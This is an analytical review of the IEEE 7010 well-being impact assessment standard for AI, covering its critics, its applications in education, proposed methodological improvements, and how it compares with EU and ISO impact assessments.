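Schiff, Rakova and Ayesh (2021), in *Explaining the Principles to Practices Gap in AI*, expanded the list to six. They put the conflict between profit and public benefit first, merged the division of labour into the problem of many hands, and added the way organisations store and share knowledge. For example, a team may discover a social harm, but if the company's fault-tracking software only has a category for bugs, the people who could fix the harm may never hear of it.

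### Six criteria for closing the gap

In the June paper, Schiff and colleagues then argue that a good framework should be broad in the effects it covers, operationalizable (people can turn it into specific actions), flexible enough for different systems, iterative, guided by clear instructions, and participatory. They consider impact assessment a promising way to meet these criteria and use IEEE 7010 as their main example. They also think impact assessment would help with the abundance of tools, since a company could identify the harms first and then pick the narrower tools it needs.

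IEEE 7010 meets most of the listed criteria. The criteria are sensible, but they are not an independent test of the standard, because four of them (breadth, flexibility, iteration and participation) closely resemble the principles in Schiff's 2019 workshop paper.

IEEE 7010 did worst on guidance. In the June paper, a "guided" framework must be easy for people of moderate skill to use and must have been tested in different contexts, with published evidence that it works. IEEE 7010 had no such evidence. Schiff and colleagues propose developing guidance for particular sectors and types of AI. In the 2021 magazine version, a framework need only be easy to understand and have enough documentation. The testing requirement is gone, as is the admission that guidance was the hardest problem. This may be because the article is shorter throughout, but the cut removed the part of the definition that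 IEEE 7010 most clearly failed to meet.

Another concession, in a footnote to the June paper, is that companies need not choose IEEE 7010, because the Canadian government and AI Now, a research institute, had also developed promising assessments. The 2021 version likewise welcomes "alternative frameworks". Most of the argument therefore supports impact assessment in general. The case for IEEE 7010 in particular depends on the standard's breadth and its use of validated indicators, and in 2020 nobody had compared its results with those of another method.

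Because an assessment alone would not get engineers and social scientists working together, Schiff and colleagues recommend mixed teams, joint training and a staff member with special responsibility for ethics, sometimes called an "ethics engineer". They also want universities to change, citing a 2019 review of about 200 courses in AI, machine learning and data science, which found that little more than one in ten mentioned ethics in the syllabus or course description.

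### When companies assess themselves

A company that uses IEEE 7010 studies its own product and is not required to publish the results or change the system. Schiff and colleagues describe the standard as part of private self-governance and do not propose an independent auditor.

The breadth of the assessment also makes it easier for a company to present itself favourably. If a product has no effect on well-being and its maker tests one indicator from each of the twelve domains, each indicator has a 2.5 per cent chance of showing an improvement by luck at the usual threshold for statistical significance. If the indicators are independent, the chance of at least one false improvement is 1 − 0.975¹², or about 26 per cent. The company could then put that improvement in its annual report and leave out the other results.

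A broad assessment also costs money. The forest example needed 6,400 interviews to detect a small change in life satisfaction, which would cost $128,000 at an assumed $20 each. A large company could afford this, but Schiff and colleagues consider the standard equally important for small and independent projects. A small developer would have to measure fewer things or accept less precise results.

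### The charge that corporate ethics deflects scrutiny

Some critics doubted that ethics documents would restrain companies. In *Better, Nicer, Clearer, Fairer* (2019), Greene, Hoffmann and Stark analysed seven public initiatives on AI ethics, including those of OpenAI and the Partnership on AI, an alliance founded by large technology companies. They found that the statements never gave business decisions the same ethical scrutiny as design decisions. The statements generally treated better design as the solution, and only one came close to suggesting that a company might not deploy a system. Consultation could also make a decision look legitimate without binding anyone. For example, the ethics board at Axon, a supplier of police equipment, could not veto the company's plans.

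IEEE's documents were not among the seven, but parts of the criticism apply to IEEE 7010. Schiff and colleagues describe how an organisation can use its results to improve an AI system, but do not discuss withdrawing one. In the June paper they give "prohibiting the use of an AI system that could be modified" as an example of a simplistic decision by non-technical staff, along with the opposite mistake of recommending a system without understanding its risks. But they share the worry about business decisions, and cite Greene and colleagues when they complain that technical fixes place too much responsibility on engineers.

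Hagendorff argued that when companies write their own ethics guidelines, they suggest to legislators that self-governance is enough and discourage binding law. He counted *Ethically Aligned Design*, the report IEEE developed alongside the standard, among the industry guidelines. This criticism doesn't fit Schiff and his colleagues well, because they asked governments to regulate in both versions of their article. But a company could still point to its well-being assessment when arguing that it needs no regulator, whatever the standard's writers intended.

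Schiff and colleagues reply that these criticisms may be partly true, or true of some organisations, but that a company consists of groups that cooperate and compete. Its conduct reflects ethical concern, profit, public image and attempts at reform all at once. If so, a bad result on the dashboard could help the employees who already wanted to change the product.

This is a fair answer to anyone who thinks all corporate ethics is a sham. It is a weaker answer to Greene and colleagues, who wrote mainly about how the statements framed the issues and acknowledged that they had no access to the decisions behind them. Sincere people can still fail to ask whether their company should build a product. Schiff and colleagues also defend their charitable view partly because it is likely to help bring about change. That may be a good reason to work with companies, but it is not evidence that companies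 will act on what they measure.

By 2021 Schiff and colleagues were giving more weight to the problem of incentives. They still rejected the idea that companies care only about profit, but they wrote that the tension between profit and public benefit "should be taken seriously". The remedies they listed included government regulation, collective industry rules, changes in public norms and companies structured to serve more than their shareholders. Most of these require pressure from outside the company. A regulator could, for example, order companies to publish their full dashboards, including the indicators that got worse.

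## What happened after publication, 2021 to 2026

By 2026 researchers had documented at least three applications of IEEE 7010, all in education. In 2020 Schiff and colleagues could not cite any. University researchers rather than companies ran all three, and none reported comparing people's well-being before and after a system was introduced, which is the standard's central measurement.

### Three applications in education

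The first application appeared in April 2021, less than a year after the standard. In *Investigating the Well-being Impacts of Educational Technologies Supported by Learning Analytics*, Hakami and Hernández-Leo (2021) applied the opening phase of the well-being impact assessment to a set of educational tools that collect and analyse data about students. They argued that the standard's metrics could help identify where such tools would raise or lower well-being. The opening phase comes before any measurement, so their assessment was a forecast.

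Their group at Universitat Pompeu Fabra in Barcelona kept working on the subject. For the dataset *Internal analysis for assessing the wellbeing impact of LA-supported learning technologies* (2021), researchers picked well-being indicators for their own tools, but outsiders need permission to see which ones. The group's project page, *WellbeingTEL*, also lists 2021 papers on the well-being effects of PyramidApp, a tool for group learning, and on teachers' views of websites for sharing lesson designs. Later papers, including one from 2024 on teachers' heart rates, mostly deal with a narrower question, the load on teachers who run a class with technology.

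The longest-running application is at AI-ALOE, a research institute that builds AI tools for adult students, many of them at technical colleges in the state of Georgia. Georgia Tech leads it, with money from the US National Science Foundation and the consultancy Accenture. In *AI Ethics*, the institute commits to following IEEE 7010 for all its tools and counts 128 indicators across the standard's twelve domains. Michael Hoffmann of Georgia Tech's School of Public Policy leads this work. Schiff was a doctoral student at the school during the standard's drafting, so personal contact may explain why the institute chose it.

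AI-ALOE (2023) reported that Hoffmann's team had turned the standard into a roadmap of eleven activities for each tool. In November 2022 the team held a focus group with Columbus Technical College about SMART, a program that assesses how well students understand a concept and gives them feedback. The recording led to a 16-page report. The institute consults people once a first version or prototype exists. It says their feedback may shape the tool's development or stop it. Letting feedback stop development goes further than Schiff and colleagues did.

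By late 2024 the team was applying the standard's steps to tools already in classrooms, according to AI-ALOE (2024). The institute's newsletter contained no well-being results, but it did contain results about learning, some with a comparison group. In classes with Jill Watson, an AI teaching assistant, 81 per cent of students stayed on the course, against 73 per cent in the control section (p = 0.026). Students who used Jill Watson more than three times also had higher marks, though keen students may use it more. The institute could therefore already run the kind of comparison that IEEE 7010 recommends, and adding a question on life satisfaction to its student surveys would have taken little extra work.

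AI-ALOE's closest published evidence on well-being concerns SAMI, a program that introduces online students to classmates with similar interests. Students said that learning what they had in common with others gave them a sense of belonging. But 53 per cent of respondents to one survey had not connected with anybody, and only 8 per cent had connected with more than five people. These results are a good argument for using several indicators, because measuring belonging alone would have missed them. AI-ALOE does not present the survey as part of its IEEE 7010 work.

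The institute could survey many students about their well-being. More than 4,500 used its tools in 310 classes in a year, according to AI-ALOE's *AI ALOE Newsletter Spring 26* (2026). A survey on that scale would raise the privacy problem again, because the institute's first anonymisation method removed only 95 per cent of personally identifiable information.

The third application is the only one with published well-being scores. Queiros, Pereira and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of a groupware lesson planning system on teachers' well-being*, asked 30 public school teachers in the Brazilian state of Pernambuco to try a prototype website for planning lessons together. In online sessions of about an hour in early 2022, each teacher explored the prototype, attempted five tasks and answered a questionnaire on three of the standard's domains: affect, community and work. Answers ran from 1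 (totally disagree) to 5 (totally agree):

| Using the prototype... | Mean score |
|---|---|
| makes me feel happy | 4.60 |
| makes me feel calm | 4.20 |
| enhances my work productivity | 4.70 |
| increases my satisfaction with work | 4.67 |

The study by Queiros and colleagues is too weakly designed to support their conclusion that such software can contribute significantly to teachers' well-being. They recruited teachers through colleagues' recommendations, had no comparison group, and surveyed the teachers only once, after a short session with a mock-up. They asked teachers to judge the effect themselves rather than measuring well-being twice. One question was whether the prototype made them feel that their supervisors cared about their welfare. An hour with a mock-up can hardly change how a supervisor behaves, so the answers are at best predictions.

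The reported mean of 5.00 for feeling part of a community also looks wrong. It is possible only if all 30 teachers gave the top answer, but a later analysis treats their answers as varying. The figure may be a median.

The teachers' comments during the tasks were more useful because a designer can act on them immediately. The teachers wanted a copied lesson plan to keep a record of its original author, and noticed that the website did not confirm when it had saved a plan. But none of the five tasks required AI, so the study provides little evidence of how well the standard works for AI systems.

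Some mentions of IEEE 7010 are easy to mistake for use. The OECD's catalogue of tools for trustworthy AI has an entry for the standard, *IEEE 7010-2020*, but its space for use cases is empty. *Co-designing an AI Impact Assessment Report Template with AI Practitioners* (Bogucka, Constantinides and colleagues, 2024) cites Schiff's work from 2020 as background, but its template draws on European law, American risk guidance and a different international standard. A company may have used IEEE 7010 privately, since nothing obliges it to publish.

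### Methods from policy evaluation

Three months after the standard came out, Marek Havrda and Bogdana Rakova proposed strengthening the assessment with techniques that governments use to evaluate policies (*Enhanced well-being assessment as basis for the practical implementation*, 2020). Havrda worked at GoodAI, an AI company in Prague. Rakova, of Accenture, had also co-written the forestry paper with Schiff.

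In their example, an imaginary company is developing an AI assistant that helps parents educate and entertain their children by suggesting games, books to read aloud and online content. The company hopes to help disadvantaged families in particular, but worries that parents will spend less time with their children or that the children will become addicted to screens. It consults regulators, local government, nurseries, kindergartens, civil society groups and parents, but not children, although the product is for them.

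Havrda and Rakova want the assessment to cover common AI principles as well as well-being. They take eight themes, including privacy, fairness and human control of technology, from an earlier review of 36 sets of principles, and suggest possible measures for them. For example, a company could ask users whether they know what data it collects, or how easily they can opt out of an automated decision. The suggestion most relevant to the assistant is to monitor whether the system manipulates people's preferences or creates addictive behaviour. Havrda and Rakova offer these measures as illustrations and do not develop a full dashboard for the company.

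Havrda and Rakova's main addition is advice on establishing cause and effect. They suggest randomised trials where possible, with chance deciding who gets the system, because a comparison group may otherwise differ from the users in unnoticed ways. If that is impractical, a company could release the system in one of two similar regions and use the other as a control. They also want evaluators to check whether effects spill over into the control group and whether some users gain while others lose.

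A randomised trial of the assistant would still be hard to run. Suppose the company offers it at randomly chosen nurseries and surveys 20 families at each. Families at the same nursery tend to have similar lives, so each extra family there adds less information than a family from elsewhere. Statisticians allow for this by multiplying the sample size by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of families surveyed per nursery and *ρ* is the share of the variation in life satisfaction that lies between nurseries. With an assumed *ρ* of 0.05, the sample must be 1.95 times as large.

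If the effect and the spread of answers were the same as in the forest example, a single survey after the trial would need 1,560 families in each group instead of 800. That would mean 156 nurseries, probably more than a pilot in one city could recruit.

Havrda and Rakova propose shared testing infrastructure, partly because of the cost. Governments or non-profits would help build it and offer it to companies for free. It would help companies decide which data to collect, how often, and how to analyse them. Bodies such as the OECD, IEEE or consumer organisations could support it, and small developers would benefit most. In 2023, Havrda and Adam Klocek returned to the problem of causation in *Well-being impact assessment of artificial intelligence*, which also proposed an open platform for these assessments.

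Havrda and Rakova also warn that metrics "inherently lead to gaming", because people who know how they will be judged work to improve the score instead of what it is meant to measure. The company with the child assistant, for example, might promise to increase the time parents and children spend together. If it counts every minute both are in the room, it can meet the target by showing videos that parents half watch while looking at their phones.

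To limit gaming, they propose treating metrics as one tool among several and revising them regularly with stakeholders. This should help, since a parent would probably notice what was wrong with the videos. But two of their other proposals could make gaming worse. They suggest including documentation practices in developers' performance targets, which would give developers a reason to make their paperwork look good. They also want companies to see the results first, in confidence, which would encourage companies to take part but make it harder for outsiders to notice a flattering choice of metrics.

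### The standard's status and the Flourishing Initiative

IEEE 7010 has not changed since 2020. IEEE lists it as active, with no revision under way in its working group. Under IEEE's rules, a standard loses its active status if it is not revised within ten years, so the group has until 2030 to complete a revision.

New work has moved to a more informal group. IEEE's *Global Artificial Intelligence Systems (AIS) Flourishing Initiative* presents this group as the continuation of IEEE 7010 and of the well-being chapter in *Ethically Aligned Design*. Anyone can join, including people who are not IEEE members. The group plans to recommend indicators, write guides for AI developers, hold workshops, run pilot projects and draft proposals for extending the standard. These plans address the complaint that IEEE 7010 came with too little guidance, and the pilots could supply the missing evidence.

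The initiative probably predates its current name. Schiff and colleagues wrote in October 2020 that a group had recently formed to help people use the standard, and IEEE still calls the initiative the "Well-being Initiative" in one place. However, IEEE gives no start date, and its descriptions list no completed guide, set of indicators or pilot. IEEE presents most of the work as something "we will produce" or as "potential work".

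### Schiff's later research

Schiff's research since 2020 supports his view that AI's effects on people are broad and easy to miss. In *The Impact of Automation and Artificial Intelligence on Worker Well-being* (2021), he and Luísa Nazareno studied what happens to people who keep their jobs as machines take over tasks. They matched estimates of automation risk for 402 occupations with answers from 2002 to 2018 in the General Social Survey, a survey of American adults. Workers in higher-risk occupations reported less stress but worse health, and their job satisfaction was either about the same or lower. The effects were concentrated among workers at the highest risk.

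A company that measured only stress would have concluded that automation was good for its staff. This is a better argument for a broad dashboard than any in the 2020 articles because it comes from data rather than an imagined case. But the study did not test IEEE 7010, since Nazareno and Schiff measured the risk of automation in whole occupations rather than the introduction of a particular AI system. People in jobs that are easy to automate may also have had worse health for other reasons.

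Schiff's research on auditors is less encouraging for the standard. For *The Emergence of Artificial Intelligence Ethics Auditing* (2024), he, Stephanie Kelley and Javier Camacho Ibáñez interviewed 34 people in seven countries who work in or around AI ethics auditing. The auditors concentrated on the technical side of AI ethics, which is bias, privacy and explainability. Their audits generally lacked strong stakeholder involvement, measures of success and external reporting.

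These are close to the faults that Schiff and colleagues criticized in 2020. The interviews therefore suggest that they were right about the problem and that their remedy had not spread. The auditors also described obstacles such as too few staff, poor data infrastructure and unclear regulations. A company that struggles to find the data for a bias test is unlikely to be ready for a survey covering twelve areas of life. The interviews cannot show how common each practice is, since 34 people are not a representative sample of the industry.

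By 2026 Schiff was also asking whether companies have a commercial reason to behave well. In 2020 he and his colleagues had listed protection of a company's reputation as a benefit of a well-being approach, without evidence that the public would notice. According to the Quello Center's announcement of his talk, *Does Responsible AI Pay?*, "we have remarkably little evidence" on whether the public rewards companies for ethical commitments.

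For the talk, Schiff drew on interviews with auditors and governance professionals, survey experiments in the United States and Germany, and a study of how many people used the chatbots Claude and ChatGPT after a dispute with the Pentagon. Their makers, Anthropic and OpenAI, had made contrasting decisions about safeguards on military AI. The announcement does not include any findings. Even a clear result would need careful interpretation, because customers who react to a well-publicised dispute may not care about a well-being dashboard. They might also reward a company for announcing an assessment, whatever the assessment found.

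### What current rules ask for

If customers do not give companies a reason to measure well-being, the law could. Several impact assessments for AI now exist in law or in international standards, but they mostly ask organisations to anticipate harm:

| Assessment | Who carries it out | What it covers | Measured well-being |
|---|---|---|---|
| IEEE 7010 (2020) | Any organisation that chooses to | Twelve domains of well-being, before and after people use the system | Recommended |
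| Fundamental rights impact assessment, EU AI Act (2024) | Public bodies, private providers of public services, and firms that use AI to assess creditworthiness or risk in life and health insurance | Affected groups, risks of harm, human oversight and risk management | Not required |
| ISO/IEC 42001 (2023) | Organisations that adopt this standard for managing AI | Potential consequences for individuals and societies, including human rights and life opportunities | Not required |
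| ISO/IEC 42005 (2025) | Any organisation that chooses to | Guidance on assessing an AI system's effects on individuals, groups and society | Not required |

The European assessment applies to uses of AI that the law classes as high-risk. Bogucka and colleagues explain that the organisation using the system carries out the assessment before deployment and updates it when needed. The first assessment can only be a prediction, because nobody has yet experienced the system in its new setting. Under the Act's original timetable, the duty would begin in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the rules for high-risk systems.

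Bogucka and colleagues developed and evaluated their own assessment template without measuring effects on people. They designed it with 14 AI practitioners and six compliance experts and tried it on an app that monitors employees' behaviour in meetings to improve the meetings. Another 13 practitioners and experts then rated the template, with average scores between 3.87 and 4.12 out of 5. These specialists found the report complete and adaptable, but their ratings do not show whether meetings became better or whether employees minded the monitoring, which an IEEE 7010 survey would cover.

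The two kinds of assessment could work together. A bank might use the European procedure to identify who could be harmed by a new credit model, then survey rejected applicants a year later to find out what happened to them. The early steps of IEEE 7010 would also help the bank list affected groups and likely harms. But the bank could meet the requirement for a fundamental rights assessment without the survey, which is the most expensive part of the standard and the most likely to produce unfavorable results.
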